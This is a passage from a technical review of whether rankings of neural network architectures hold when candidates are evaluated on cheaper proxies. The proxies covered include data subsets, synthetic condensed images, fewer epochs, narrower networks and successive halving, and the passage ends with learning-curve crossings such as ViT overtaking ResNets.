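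The method requires 250 full training runs before it saves any time. Including those runs, Jain and colleagues report about 1,840 seconds per architecture when they use the method on 200 new ones and about 1,500 seconds with 400, compared with about 7,100 seconds for full training. The method makes sense for a search over hundreds of candidates but not for a comparison of ten.

### Easy examples or hard ones?

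Researchers disagree about which examples are useful. Yao and colleagues favour images that are difficult for the network, at least late in training, while Jain and colleagues favour easy ones. In *Less is More*, Moser, Raue and colleagues (2022) compared six ways of sampling CIFAR-100 and got their best results by removing the difficult or unusual images. Keeping the images with the highest loss gave weaker results.

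They ran four search algorithms on 25%, 50% and 75% of the training images. Each search chose a design from the NAS-Bench-201 catalogue, and they trained that design on the full dataset three times. The table gives the final accuracy in percent for two of the algorithms, DARTS and GDAS. GDAS samples one candidate operation at a time.

| Data used for the search | DARTS | GDAS |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 47.3 | 74.3 |
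| Random 50% | 18.3 | 74.4 |
| Random 25% | 18.3 | 60.4 |
| Random 25%, equal share of each class | 18.3 | 45.9 |
| 25%, without the images farthest from their class average | 60.8 | 74.6 |
| 25%, without the images with the highest loss | 57.0 | 65.6 |

Moser and colleagues emphasise that some subsets led to much better designs than the full dataset. In their most striking case, a slower version of DARTS found a design with 75.2% accuracy in 13 hours using a quarter of the data, compared with 53.7% in 54 hours using all of it.

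More likely, DARTS was failing on the full data. An ordinary ResNet reaches 70.9% in this catalogue, so a search that returns a 47.3% design has not found the best architecture, and a subset on which DARTS finds a better design is not reproducing the full-data ranking. On most random subsets, DARTS chose a design made entirely of skip connections, which pass their input on unchanged and have no weights to train. Favoring skip connections is a known weakness of DARTS, and the subsets made it worse.

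GDAS is a better test because it worked properly on the full data. It lost nothing with a random half of the images, but lost 14 points with a random quarter. Removing unusual images from each class avoided the loss. Giving each class an equal share led to an even worse design than plain random sampling. However, Moser and colleagues drew each subset once and ran each search once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

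### Using fewer classes

Taking 10% of CIFAR-100 leaves only 50 images in each of its 100 classes, which Park found was too few for the networks to train properly. Park instead halved the dataset by dropping some images from each class, then removed the classes with the lowest weights until 20 classes and 10% of the data were left. The correlation with the full data was 0.975, compared with 0.955 for random choice (see the table above). With 5% of the data, the networks did not train successfully under either method.

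However, removing classes changes the task. Telling 20 kinds of object apart is easier than telling 100 apart, and most of Park's variants had a higher accuracy on the subset than on the full data. Their ranking still held, perhaps because the variants differed so much, with accuracies from 49.7% to 69.6% on the full data.

Removing too many classes can erase the differences between architectures. The benchmark *Few-Class Arena* (2024) compares ResNets trained on subsets of ImageNet with 2 to 1,000 classes. Larger ResNets did better than smaller ones when there were many classes, but not reliably when there were only a few. A researcher who compared network sizes on a handful of ImageNet classes could therefore conclude that size hardly matters. Keeping all the classes and using fewer images from each avoids this problem, as long as enough images per class remain to train on.

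### Synthetic images

Dataset condensation replaces the training set with a very small number of artificial images, optimised so that a network trained on them learns as much as possible. One early method works by matching gradients, the directions in which training changes a network's weights. It adjusts the pixels of the synthetic set $\mathcal{S}$ to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta_0}\left[\sum_{t} D\big(\nabla_\theta L^{\mathcal{S}}(\theta_t),\, \nabla_\theta L^{\mathcal{T}}(\theta_t)\big)\right],$$

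where $\mathcal{T}$ is the real dataset, $L^{\mathcal{S}}$ and $L^{\mathcal{T}}$ are the losses on the two sets, $\theta_t$ are the weights at step $t$ and $D$ is a distance. If the two gradients agree at every step, a few synthetic images train the network in the same way as thousands of real ones. Other methods match the network's internal features or its whole path through training.

Such a tiny dataset would greatly reduce the compute needed for architecture search, and the first results were promising. Across 720 small convolutional networks, the ranking on images from gradient matching had a Spearman's rho of 0.79 with the full-data ranking. In *DC-BENCH*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2022) repeated the test with 100 random networks from the NAS-Bench-201 catalogue. They trained each network on CIFAR-10 images for 50 passes with five seeds and compared the ranking with the catalogue's.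 The table also gives the full-data accuracy of the network that ranked first on each set. The best network in the catalogue reaches 94.4%.

| Training set | Spearman's rho | Accuracy of top choice (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All of CIFAR-10 | 0.75 | 93.5 |
| Real images near the centres of their class (K-Center) | 0.11 | 91.8 |
| Random real images | −0.06 | 91.9 |
| Synthetic, matching the training path | −0.09 | 73.5 |
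| Synthetic, matching gradients | −0.19 | 86.4 |
| Synthetic, matching gradients of altered images | −0.37 | 73.5 |
| Synthetic, matching features | −0.37 | 92.2 |
| Synthetic, from a kernel method (KIP) | −0.50 | 92.9 |

With 100 networks, a correlation between about −0.2 and 0.2 is indistinguishable from zero. Neither set of real images gave a ranking clearly related to the full-data ranking, and three of the five synthetic sets gave rankings closer to the reverse order. The top choices varied almost at random. The set with the worst correlation led to the best network of any small set, and two of the others led to a network about 21 points below the best.

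Gradient matching gave 0.79 in one test and −0.19 in the other. One reason is that the 720 networks were all closely related to the network that had produced the images. Cui and colleagues made all their synthetic images with a simple three-layer convolutional network, and the benefit largely disappeared on other architectures. With ten images per class, the convolutional network reached 63.7% accuracy when trained on images from path matching, compared with 41.2% when trained on real images near the class centres. The same two sets gave 31.6% and 31.0% when averaged over an MLP, two ResNets and a vision transformer (an image network based on attention). Synthetic images thus favour networks that resemble the one that made them, which is a serious fault in a test meant to compare architectures.

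The size of the networks also matters. Networks in NAS-Bench-201 have about 17 layers and did so badly on the condensed images that Cui and colleagues cut the number of repeated blocks from 15 to 3 for the search. This change reduces agreement somewhat, as the 0.75 for the full dataset shows, though shorter training and a different validation set may explain part of the drop. The smaller networks were also ranked incorrectly on random real images, so the failure is not specific to synthetic data.

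Some architectures need many examples to do well. A ResNet-152 reached 45.6% accuracy on 300 real images per class and 70.3% on 1,000, while the three-layer network reached about 50% with 50 images per class. A test with 10 or 50 images per class will therefore probably underrate the larger network, whichever images are chosen.

Methods for making synthetic images have improved since then. *DataDAM* (Sajedi, Khaki and colleagues, 2023) matches the regions of each image that many untrained networks respond to most strongly. Trained on 50 of these images per class, the small three-layer network used in most condensation studies reaches 67.0% on CIFAR-10, compared with 84.8% when trained on the whole dataset. The paper presents architecture search as one use for the images, but Cui and colleagues had already shown that high accuracy on that network is a poor guide to rankings of other architectures.

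Larger synthetic sets don't solve the problem either. Cui and colleagues found that condensed images lost their advantage over random real ones beyond about 200 images per class, or 4% of CIFAR-10. Random subsets begin to rank Park's ResNet-20 variants well at roughly the same size, so there is so far little reason to prefer synthetic images to real ones at sizes where rankings become reliable.

### Recommendation data

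The largest comparison of sampling methods comes from recommendation systems, which use past ratings, clicks or purchases to predict what each user will want next. Sachdeva, Wu and McAuley (2022), in *On Sampling Collaborative Filtering Datasets*, trained about 400,000 models, the equivalent of nine months on one GPU. They compared seven algorithms on six public datasets with between 13,000 and 4.4 million interactions. They drew subsets with 16 sampling methods, keeping 80%, 60%, 40%, 20%, 10% or 1% of the interactions.

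They score each method by an average of Kendall's tau,

$$\Psi(\mathcal{D}, s) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{f}\sum_{m}\sum_{p} \tau\big(R_{f,m},\, R^{s,p}_{f,m}\big),$$

where $R_{f,m}$ is the ranking of the algorithms on the full dataset $\mathcal{D}$, $R^{s,p}_{f,m}$ is the ranking on a subset of $p$ percent drawn by method $s$, and $K$ is the number of terms. The sum runs over three kinds of task $f$ (predicting ratings, predicting which items a user will choose, and predicting the next item in a sequence) and the accuracy measures $m$ that suit each one. The table gives the score for half of the methods, averaged over the six datasets.

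| What the subset keeps | Average tau |
|---|---|
| Interactions that a simple model finds hardest | 0.48 |
| All interactions of randomly chosen users | 0.43 |
| Random interactions | 0.41 |
| Each user's most recent interactions | 0.41 |
| Interactions reached by random walks between users and items | 0.40 |
| The same share of every user's interactions | 0.34 |
| Interactions of the best-connected users and items | 0.27 |
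| Interactions of the most active users | 0.19 |

Most methods score around 0.4, which would mean that about 30% of the pairs changed order. But the average includes subsets with 80% of the data and with 1%, so it doesn't describe any particular size. Agreement rose steadily with the amount of data, and Sachdeva and colleagues consider 50–60% of the data enough for an accurate comparison. The rankings are also very short. Only three algorithms could predict ratings, so a single swap reduces tau from 1 to 0.33.

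Keeping only the most active users was the worst of the 16 methods, though it is common practice because it makes the data denser and easier for large models to learn from. On the two largest datasets its scores were −0.04 and −0.02, so its rankings had no relation to the full-data ones. Stratifying by user also did worse than plain random sampling, mostly because of its results on the three Amazon datasets, where the average user has only four or five interactions. Keeping 20% of such a short history leaves about one interaction, which may be too little for any algorithm to learn the user's taste.

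The best method, SVP-CF, uses the same intuition as Park's. It trains a low-compute model on the full dataset and keeps the interactions on which that model has the largest average error during training. This assumes that interactions that are easy for one algorithm are easy for all, so removing them should not change the ranking. Most of its lead over random sampling comes from one dataset, Amazon reviews of video games, where it scored 0.33 and random sampling scored 0.05.

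Under heavy sampling, simple algorithms rose in the ranking. The two that rose most were one that recommends the most popular items to everyone and one that learns only how generously each user rates and how well-liked each item is. The larger neural networks fell, which Sachdeva and colleagues attribute to overfitting, meaning that the networks learned patterns in the small sample that don't hold for new data. A researcher who tested on 1% of the data would therefore tend to choose a simpler method than the one that works best on the full data. This is compatible with the ranking hypothesis, which excludes such simple models, but it matters in practice because they are the usual baselines in recommendation research. Tuning may also have played a part, since Sachdeva and colleagues tuned the learning rate only on the three smallest datasets.

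No sampling method was best on all six datasets. Random walks scored 0.60 on Amazon magazine reviews, the highest of any method, but only 0.14 on a dataset of beer reviews. Sachdeva and colleagues therefore trained a model, DATA-GENIE, to predict which sampling method would best preserve the ranking, using features such as how interactions are spread over users and items. It picked the best method 54% of the time, compared with 31% for always using the method that was best overall. They report that, using DATA-GENIE, 10% of the data was enough to preserve the ranking, which made training 5.8 times as fast. But the test cases were new combinations of accuracy measure and subset size on the same six datasets. Predicting the best method for a new dataset would be harder, because DATA-GENIE would have no earlier results from that dataset.

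## What else can be cut, and can weak candidates be dropped early?

Besides using fewer examples, researchers reduce the computation needed to compare architectures by training for fewer epochs, shrinking the images and making the networks narrower, often all at once. *EcoNAS* (Zhou, Zhou et al., 2020) tested which of these cuts preserve the ranking.

They built 50 convolutional networks at random. Each was a stack of repeated blocks, called cells, with operations drawn from a list of 13 that included pooling and convolutions of several sizes. They first trained every network on CIFAR-10 in the original setting, with 36 channels in the first cell, images of 32×32 pixels, all the training data and 600 epochs. They then examined 200 reduced settings that combined cuts in four quantities:

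- 24, 18, 12 or 8 channels
- images 24, 16, 12 or 8 pixels wide
- a random 50%, 25% or 12.5% of the training data
- 30, 60, 90 or 120 epochs

Each step down in channels, image size or data roughly halves the computation. Zhou and colleagues computed Spearman's rho between each setting's ranking of the networks and the ranking after 600 epochs.

### All the data for fewer epochs

Training on half of the images for 60 epochs takes as many weight updates as training on all of them for 30. With equal numbers of updates on CIFAR-10, training on all the images for fewer epochs gave a ranking closer to the original than training on a subset for more epochs, especially in the longer runs. Agreement with the original ranking improved most between 30 and 60 epochs and only slowly after that.

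This may not hold for much larger datasets. On the catalyst data, Gasteiger and colleagues found the two approaches about equally good, and even a few passes over the 134 million examples may need more computation than a group has available.

Training for fewer epochs can also reverse a ranking. Zhou and colleagues trained two networks for 600 epochs and again for 30, with all other settings unchanged. After 30 epochs, network B led network A by 86.2% to 82.4%, but after 600, A led by 95.3% to 94.6%.

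### Narrower networks and smaller images

Cutting channels preserved the ranking better than cutting image size. In most cases, using fewer channels reduced computation and also made the ranking agree better with the original. Smaller images usually lowered the agreement, though the trend was less regular. One plausible reason for the drop is that the candidates differed in filter size, and a 7×7 filter covers most of an 8×8 image.

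The table gives rho for five settings. NASNet and AmoebaNet are designs from earlier architecture searches, and their rows show the settings those searches used.

| Setting | Channels | Image width | Data | Epochs | Spearman's rho |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASNet | 36 | 32 | all | 20 | 0.65 |
| AmoebaNet | 24 | 32 | all | 25 | 0.70 |
| Very small, short training | 8 | 8 | all | 35 | 0.74 |
| Half the data | 12 | 16 | half | 60 | 0.79 |
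| EcoNAS | 8 | 8 | all | 60 | 0.85 |

If the scores are roughly normal, a rho of 0.65 means about 27% of pairs of networks change order, and a rho of 0.85 means about 17% do. The two older searches also stacked fewer cells than the final networks had, and Zhou and colleagues found that this harms the ranking. The EcoNAS setting ranked the networks better than the setting with half the data, and used about a quarter as much computation.

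With 50 networks, the 95% interval for a rho of 0.70 is about 0.52 to 0.82, and for 0.85 it is 0.75 to 0.91. The difference between the best and worst rows is probably real, but the order of the middle rows is less certain. The EcoNAS setting was among the best of 200 settings tested on the same 50 networks, so part of its lead is probably luck. Zhou and colleagues checked for this by testing some settings on 100 networks, with consistent results. They also recomputed rho while ignoring accuracy differences below 0.15 points, and the new values correlated at 0.96 with the old ones.

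Zhou and colleagues suspect that narrower networks give a better ranking because they overfit less. Networks with fewer channels had a smaller gap between training and test accuracy, and rankings were more reliable in settings with a smaller gap.

This seems to contradict the ranking hypothesis, which requires very large networks. However, Bornschein and colleagues tuned each network and trained it for a very long time, while Zhou and colleagues used one set of hyperparameters and short runs. A narrow network may get closer to its final accuracy in 60 epochs than a wide one does. Also, one experiment varies the amount of data, while the other varies the network.

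Making a network too narrow can weaken its correlation with the full network. *NAS-Bench-1Shot1* (2020) describes a similar test with 150 architectures, in which a network of nine cells started with 2, 4, 8, 16 or 36 channels. The correlation with the full networks rose up to 16 channels and fell at 36. This supports cutting the width of a wide network, but the best width was twice what Zhou and colleagues chose.

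### Small versions of ImageNet

Researchers often use smaller versions of ImageNet to save computation. *A Downsampled Variant of ImageNet as an Alternative to the CIFAR datasets* (2017) introduced versions at 16×16, 32×32 and 64×64 pixels that keep all 1,000 classes and every image. The catalogue NAS-Bench-201 uses a smaller dataset, ImageNet-16-120, which has 16×16 images from only 120 classes.

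There is little direct evidence that rankings on these copies agree with rankings on full-size ImageNet. In *NATS-Bench* (2020), architectures ranked similarly on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-16-120, but Kendall's tau between the datasets fell sharply when only the best architectures were included. All three datasets consist of tiny images, so their agreement doesn't show that the ranking would hold at normal size.

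*Is it enough to optimize CNN architectures on ImageNet?* (Tuggener et al., 2021) compares the errors of 500 architectures on full-size ImageNet with their errors on other datasets and finds a medium correlation for CIFAR-100. But ImageNet and CIFAR-100 contain different photographs and classes, so image size is only one possible cause of the disagreement.

Zhou and colleagues came closer to a direct test with ProxylessNAS, a method that searches on ImageNet itself. Halving both the number of channels and the width of the images cut the search from 8 GPU days to 4. The reduced search found a design with an error of 23.2%, compared with 23.3% and 25.4% for two designs from the original method. This is encouraging for the winning design, but it doesn't show how the other candidates would have ranked.

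Some combinations of cuts can preserve most of the order on ImageNet. *Accel-NASBench* (2024) describes an automatic search for training settings that save computation while keeping the ranking of a set of networks. The settings it found used 5.6 times less computation than full training and reached a tau of 0.93 in validation, so fewer than 4% of pairs changed order. Finding such settings requires training some networks in full first.

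### Dropping candidates in stages

All these methods give every candidate the same amount of training, even clearly bad ones. A search can save more by testing all candidates briefly and continuing only with the best.

EcoNAS is an evolutionary search, which makes small random changes to good networks and tests the results. To drop weak candidates early, it creates 16 new networks in each cycle and trains them for 20 epochs, then trains the best 8 for another 20 and the best 4 for 20 more. This takes 560 epochs in total, an average of 35 per network, while training all 16 for 60 epochs would take 960.

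EcoNAS's search used 8 GPU days, compared with 3,150 for AmoebaNet, and found a network with a test error of 2.62% on CIFAR-10. The two published AmoebaNet designs have errors of 3.34% and 2.55%. Only part of the 400-fold reduction in computation came from a better proxy benchmark. EcoNAS tried about 1,000 networks and AmoebaNet's search about 20,000, so each network took roughly 20 times less computation, and the rest of the reduction came from trying fewer networks.

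To isolate the effect of the tiers, Zhou and colleagues also ran a search that trained every network for 35 epochs, which adds up to the same total. It found a network with 2.94% error. They report one result per search, so luck may explain part of the difference.

Successive halving is the general form of this idea. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024) defines it with a smallest budget $b_{\min}$, a largest budget $b_{\max}$ and a constant $\eta$ of at least 2. The budget can be epochs or training examples. Every candidate first trains with budget $b_{\min}$. The best $1/\eta$ go on to the next round with $\eta$ times the budget, and this repeats until the survivors reach $b_{\max}$. With $n = \eta^K$ candidates and $b_{\min} = b_{\max}/n$, each round uses as much computation as one full run, so the total is $K + 1$ full runs instead of $n$. For example, 64 candidates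 with $\eta = 2$ take the computation of 7 full runs.

Suppose a researcher has eight architectures and 64,000 examples, and uses successive halving to drop the worse half of the architectures each round. The table gives made-up error rates in percent. Parentheses mark errors the researcher never measures because the architecture has already been dropped.

| Architecture | 8,000 examples | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 |
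|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 17 | 15 | 13.5 |
| B | 21 | 18 | 16 | (15) |
| C | 22 | 19 | (17) | (16) |
| D | 23 | 20 | (18) | (17) |
| E | 24 | (18.5) | (14) | (11) |
| F, G, H | 26–30 | (22–26) | (20–24) | (18–22) |

In the first round, A to D have the lowest errors and go on to 16,000 examples. A and B survive the second round, A wins the third, and the researcher trains A on the full dataset. The four rounds process 256,000 examples, compared with 512,000 for training all eight in full. But E, which was dropped after placing fifth in the first round, would have been the best by 2.5 points. It learns slowly at first and overtakes the others later.

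If the first round had used 16,000 examples, E would not have been dropped. The first round would keep A, B, C and E, the second would keep A and E, and E would win on the full data. This takes 384,000 examples, 50% more than the original schedule.

The procedure works only if the curves of dropped candidates don't later cross those of the survivors. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness Of Early Discarding After One Epoch* (Egele, Mohr and colleagues, 2024) points out that methods based on successive halving make this assumption implicitly. The survey *Learning Curves for Decision Making in Supervised Machine Learning* (2022) notes that the procedure also considers only the latest measurement, so it ignores how quickly a candidate is improving.

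### How often do the curves cross?

The largest collections of learning curves cover tabular data. In *LCDB 1.0*, Mohr, Viering and colleagues (2023) trained 20 standard classifiers on some 200 datasets, starting from 16 examples and repeating each measurement on 25 splits. For each pair, they estimated how often the classifier that was worse at 16 examples was better at the largest size.

Whether the classifier that starts ahead stays ahead depends heavily on which two are compared. Gradient boosting and random forests, which combine many decision trees, were likely to overtake a classifier that started ahead of them and were hardly ever overtaken when they started ahead. The perceptron, a simple linear classifier, rarely recovered from a bad start and often lost an early lead. An overall rate would therefore be a poor guide to any particular comparison. These estimates use only the first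 and last training set sizes, so they miss pairs whose learning curves cross twice.

Yan and colleagues extended the collection to 32 classifiers in 2025 and tested how much crossing curves harm successive halving. They compared five classifiers whose curves rarely cross with five whose curves often do. In the first group, successive halving nearly always picked the best or second-best classifier. In the second, when it started at 16 examples, it picked neither in about 80% of cases, which is worse than the 60% expected from picking at random. The gap between the groups narrowed when the first round used 59 examples.

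Yan and colleagues chose the second group of classifiers because their curves cross, so that group shows how bad the problem can get but not how common it is. They also used default hyperparameters. About 15% of curves were badly behaved, meaning that the error rose with more data or the curve bent the wrong way. The share was 28% for the multilayer perceptron, and 17% after standardising the inputs (rescaling each to a mean of zero and the same spread). Many of the multilayer perceptron's sudden peaks occurred because the last batch of each epoch held only one or a few examples at certain training-set sizes. TabNet, a neural network for tables, had badly behaved curves on 74% of datasets, mostly with small training sets, though it generally did well with large ones. Yan and colleagues suspect that its default settings suit only large datasets, in which case a researcher who dropped it early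 could be rejecting the settings rather than the design.

Crossings seem to do less harm when the budget is measured in epochs. Egele and colleagues tested fully connected networks on 17 datasets. They trained 200 random configurations for one epoch each on all the training data, then trained the best three for 100 epochs. This takes 500 epochs, compared with 20,000 for training all 200 in full. The final result was about as good as full training on many of the datasets, but significantly worse on some. Successive halving did little or no better than giving every candidate the same fixed number of epochs.

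Early dropping looks safe in this experiment for two reasons. First, many of the random configurations were hopeless. On some datasets about 80% of them did worse than always giving the same answer, and one epoch is enough to remove those. Second, the method only had to find one of the best final networks, so it didn't need to preserve the ranking. On every dataset, some of the best final networks were also among the best after one epoch, and many other good networks could have started slowly without affecting the result. Neither reason applies to a group that compares a handful of strong, carefully designed architectures.

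For convolutional networks on NAS-Bench-201, *RANK-NOSH* (2021) found a rho of about 0.6 between accuracy after a few epochs and accuracy after full training, and rho rose steadily with further training. Zhou and colleagues got higher values partly by training longer and partly by lowering the learning rate all the way to its final value within the shortened run. A network stopped partway through a long run still has a high learning rate, so its accuracy at that point predicts its final accuracy less reliably.

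### What newer search methods use

Many search methods from 2025 and 2026 rely less on shortened training. Some score networks without training them, while others train a few networks in full and predict the accuracy of the rest.

Training-free scores come from one or two passes of a small batch of images through a network with random weights. A score called NASWOT, for example, records which units are active for each image. It then computes

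$$s = \ln \left|\det K\right|,$$

where the entry $K_{ij}$ counts the units that are in the same state for images $i$ and $j$. The score is high if the untrained network already responds differently to different images.

The scores vary widely in quality. *ZAPS* (Touayouch, Najem and Benjelloun, 2026) lists 13, whose rho with true accuracy on NAS-Bench-201 for CIFAR-10 ranges from −0.27 to 0.78. Counting a network's weights or operations is among the better ones, with a rho of about 0.7. *InTrain* (2026) introduces a score with a tau of 0.67 to 0.68 on all three of the catalogue's datasets, so it puts about one pair of networks in six in the wrong order. Its rho of 0.86 is well above the 0.6 for a few epochs of real training on the same catalogue. But the catalogue contains many poor designs, which are easy to rank, and counting operations remains competitive there.

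*PrototypeNAS* (2026) tested four of these scores on image and time-series tasks for small processors. None had a high tau on every dataset, but on each dataset at least one did better than an operation count, so the method combines all four.

Learned predictors estimate an architecture's accuracy from its description, after training on examples of fully trained networks. *NN-Former* (2025), which presents one such predictor, shows a limit on how well they can rank. In NAS-Bench-201, tau between the rankings of fully trained networks by validation accuracy and by test accuracy is only 0.89. A predictor that learned the validation accuracies perfectly would still put 5–6% of the pairs in the wrong order on the test set.

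Touayouch and colleagues combine the two approaches. They start with the full-training accuracies of 50 architectures, half from the region with the best training-free scores and half from the whole catalogue. They train a model to predict accuracy from the scores and the architecture's structure, then use it to choose two more batches of 75, preferring architectures with a high or uncertain prediction. This brings the total to 200 of the 15,625 architectures. On average, these included 52 of the true best 100 on CIFAR-10 and 66 on CIFAR-100, whereas 200 random picks would include about one. The initial choice of scores used the true accuracies of the whole catalogue, which a real search wouldn't have. When they chose the scores on a different dataset instead, the share of the best 100 found changed by at most 5.2 percentage points.

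## Why does one architecture overtake another as data grow?

Two learning curves cross when the architecture that does worse on little data gains more from each additional example. Power laws show how this happens. Curves with the same exponent never cross, so let both the constant and the exponent differ:

$$C_A(n) = a\,n^{-\alpha}, \qquad C_B(n) = b\,n^{-\beta}, \qquad b > a,\quad \beta > \alpha.$$

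B has the larger constant, so it starts out worse, and the larger exponent, so its error falls faster. Setting the two errors equal and solving for $n$ gives the crossing:

$$n^* = \left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{1/(\beta-\alpha)}.$$

A is better below $n^*$ and B is better above it. Dividing one curve by the other shows how far apart they are at the full size $N$:

$$\frac{C_A(N)}{C_B(N)} = \left(\frac{N}{n^*}\right)^{\beta-\alpha}.$$

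Suppose architecture A has an error of $n^{-0.2}$ and architecture B an error of $4n^{-0.3}$, where $n$ is the number of training examples. A has the lower error until $n = 4^{10}$, or about 1.05 million examples, after which B does.

| Training examples | Error of A | Error of B |
|---|---|---|
| 128,000 | 0.095 | 0.117 |
| 1.28 million | 0.060 | 0.059 |
| 10 million | 0.040 | 0.032 |

A researcher who compares the two on 128,000 examples will choose A, which has a clear lead. If the full dataset has 1.28 million examples, this is the wrong choice, but it raises the error by only 2%, which could easily be less than the seed noise. If the full dataset has 10 million examples, it raises the error by 25%. A reversal therefore matters more the further the full dataset is past the crossing. Similarly, Yan and colleagues report regret because classifiers whose curves cross may still end up with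 nearly equal errors.

The crossing point is hard to predict because its formula divides by the difference between the exponents, so a small error in either exponent can move it a long way. The curves would cross at about 300,000 examples if B's exponent were 0.31 instead of 0.30, and at 4.9 million if it were 0.29.

Curves can also cross when the exponents are the same but the errors level off at different floors. With $C_A(n) = E_A + a\,n^{-\alpha}$ and $C_B(n) = E_B + b\,n^{-\alpha}$, where B has the lower floor and the larger constant, the crossing is at

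$$n^* = \left(\frac{b-a}{E_A-E_B}\right)^{1/\alpha}.$$

For example, if architecture A's error after training on $n$ examples is $0.05 + n^{-0.5}$ and B's is $0.04 + 2n^{-0.5}$, the curves cross at 10,000 examples, where both errors are 6%. Beyond that, B's lead grows towards one percentage point. If both curves were pure power laws, with no constant term, both errors would fall towards zero and the absolute gap would eventually shrink. If the constant terms and the exponents both differ, the curves can cross twice.

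Real curves need not follow either formula. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) notes that error can fall exponentially if a clear margin separates the classes, or if someone actively selects the training examples. A curve measured on selected examples may therefore have a different shape from one measured on random examples. Sengupta, Goel and Chakraborty (2025) warn in *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* that power laws fitted to one kind of architecture do not always apply to another.

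### Vision Transformers and ResNets

The best-known reversal is between convolutional networks and the Vision Transformer (ViT), which Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*. A convolutional layer applies the same filters to every small neighbourhood of an image. This builds in the assumptions that nearby pixels belong together and that an object looks the same wherever it appears. A ViT cuts a 224×224-pixel image into 196 patches of 16×16 pixels, and its attention layers can combine information from any of them. Beyond the division into patches, it has to learn almost everything about the layout of images from data.

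Dosovitskiy and colleagues pretrained ViTs on three datasets, then fine-tuned them on ImageNet by continuing training from the pretrained weights. The largest dataset, JFT-300M, is a private Google collection of 303 million automatically labeled photographs. The table gives the resulting ImageNet accuracy in percent. The ResNet results come from Kolesnikov, Beyer and colleagues (2019). *Big Transfer (BiT)* pretrained a very wide ResNet-152 on the same three datasets.

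| Network | Weights | ImageNet (1.3 million) | ImageNet-21k (14 million) | JFT-300M (303 million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152, four times as wide | 928 million | 81.3 | 85.4 | 87.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | 86 million | 77.9 | 84.0 | 84.2 |
| ViT-L/16 | 307 million | 76.5 | 85.2 | 87.1 |
| ViT-H/14 | 632 million | not reported | 85.1 | 88.0 |

After pretraining on ImageNet, the best ViT was 3.4 points behind the ResNet. After ImageNet-21k, they were almost level, and after JFT-300M, the largest ViT was ahead. These results slightly favour the ResNet, which was fine-tuned on larger images. With larger images and averaged weights, ViT-L/16 reached 87.8% and ViT-H/14 reached 88.6%. The lead over the ResNet is small, but pretraining ViT-L/16 took about a fifteenth of the ResNet's compute.

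The three datasets contain different images and classes, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of dataset size. Dosovitskiy and colleagues therefore also trained on random subsets of JFT with 9, 30 and 90 million images. ViT-B/32, a version with larger patches, needs about as much compute as a ResNet-50. It did much worse than the ResNet-50 on 9 million images, which is 3% of JFT, but better on 90 million or more. ViT-L/16 and a double-width ResNet-152 changed places in the same way. On all of JFT, ViT-B/32 led by 3.2 points and ViT-L/16 by 1.3 after fine-tuning on ImageNet.

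This result doesn't refute the ranking hypothesis of Bornschein and colleagues. The subsets come from one distribution, as the hypothesis requires, but Dosovitskiy and colleagues deliberately used the same hyperparameters for every subset and added no extra regularization for the smaller ones. Larger ViTs also did better on JFT, so the smaller ViTs didn't meet the hypothesis's condition on model size. The result does suggest that rankings can be unreliable when researchers take the usual shortcut of keeping one set of hyperparameters and reducing only the data.

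The trained ViTs show why built-in assumptions matter less with more data. Each patch has a position embedding, a list of numbers that marks its place in the image. At the start of training, these embeddings contain no information about the two-dimensional layout. By the end, neighbouring patches had similar embeddings, as did patches in the same row or column. Because the network had learned the layout itself, building it into the embeddings did not improve accuracy. In a test by Dosovitskiy and colleagues with five labelled images per class, accuracy was 64.0% with the layout built in, 64.2% with the patches simply numbered in order, and 61.4% with no position information.

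### Capacity ceilings and uneven overfitting

Reversals also happen between two sizes of the same design. In the table, ViT-L/16 was 1.4 points behind the smaller ViT-B/16 when pretrained on ImageNet and 3.0 points ahead when pretrained on JFT-300M.

One cause is a capacity ceiling. Going from 14 million to 303 million images raised the accuracy of ViT-B/16 by only 0.2 points, while ViT-L/16 gained 2.0. Kolesnikov and colleagues found that a standard ResNet-50 could even do worse after JFT-300M than after the smaller ImageNet-21k. Anyone who tested only that network, they note, might conclude that more data brings no benefit. A common formula for the loss of a network with $P$ weights and $n$ training examples separates the two limits:

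$$L(P, n) = L_\infty + \frac{A}{P^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{n^{\beta}}.$$

More data reduces only the last term. The error of a network of fixed size therefore can't fall below the sum of the first two terms, and a small network's error levels off at a higher value than a large one's, as in the second derivation.

The other cause is overfitting, which affects some designs more than others. On ImageNet, ViT-L/16 did worse than ViT-B/16 even though Dosovitskiy and colleagues had tuned three settings that limit overfitting. On the small subsets of JFT, ViTs overfitted more than ResNets that needed similar compute. More data reduces overfitting in every network, and the networks that overfitted most have the most to gain. (The same may explain why narrower versions of GemNet-OC did best on small molecular datasets.)

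A reversal on the full dataset can also be an artefact of training too briefly. Kolesnikov and colleagues first pretrained a network on ImageNet-21k for as long as is usual for ImageNet, processing about 100 million images. It performed worse than a network pretrained on ImageNet alone, although it had seen ten times as many different images. The larger dataset gave better results only when they trained for three or ten times as long. A full-data ranking from runs that are too short may therefore be wrong, even if the ranking on the subset is right.

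### Better recipes and stronger convolutional networks

Much of the ViT's disadvantage on ImageNet came from how it was trained. *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention* (Touvron, Cord and colleagues, 2020) kept the architecture of ViT-B/16 and changed the training procedure, which included showing the network several altered copies of each image. With ImageNet as the only training data, accuracy rose from 77.9% to 83.1%. That is close to the 84.0% it had reached with the old procedure after pretraining on 14 million images.

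Convolutional networks still had an advantage on ImageNet, but a much smaller one. Touvron and colleagues trained RegNetY-16GF, a convolutional network about the same size as the transformer, on the same data and with the same image alterations. It reached 82.9% accuracy, compared with 81.8% for the transformer before fine-tuning on larger images.

Touvron and colleagues also transferred some of that advantage through distillation, in which one network, the student, learns from the predictions of another, the teacher, as well as from the true labels. The student reached 81.9% accuracy with a transformer as teacher and 82.7% with a convolutional teacher of nearly the same accuracy. They suggest that the student probably picked up some of the convolutional network's built-in assumptions from its predictions.

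Designers can also combine convolution and attention in one network, as *CoAtNet* (2021) does. After pretraining on ImageNet-21k, this network reached 88.56% accuracy on ImageNet. ViT-H/14 had reached 88.55% after pretraining on JFT-300M, which is 23 times larger than ImageNet-21k. On this measure, adding convolution made up for having much less pretraining data.

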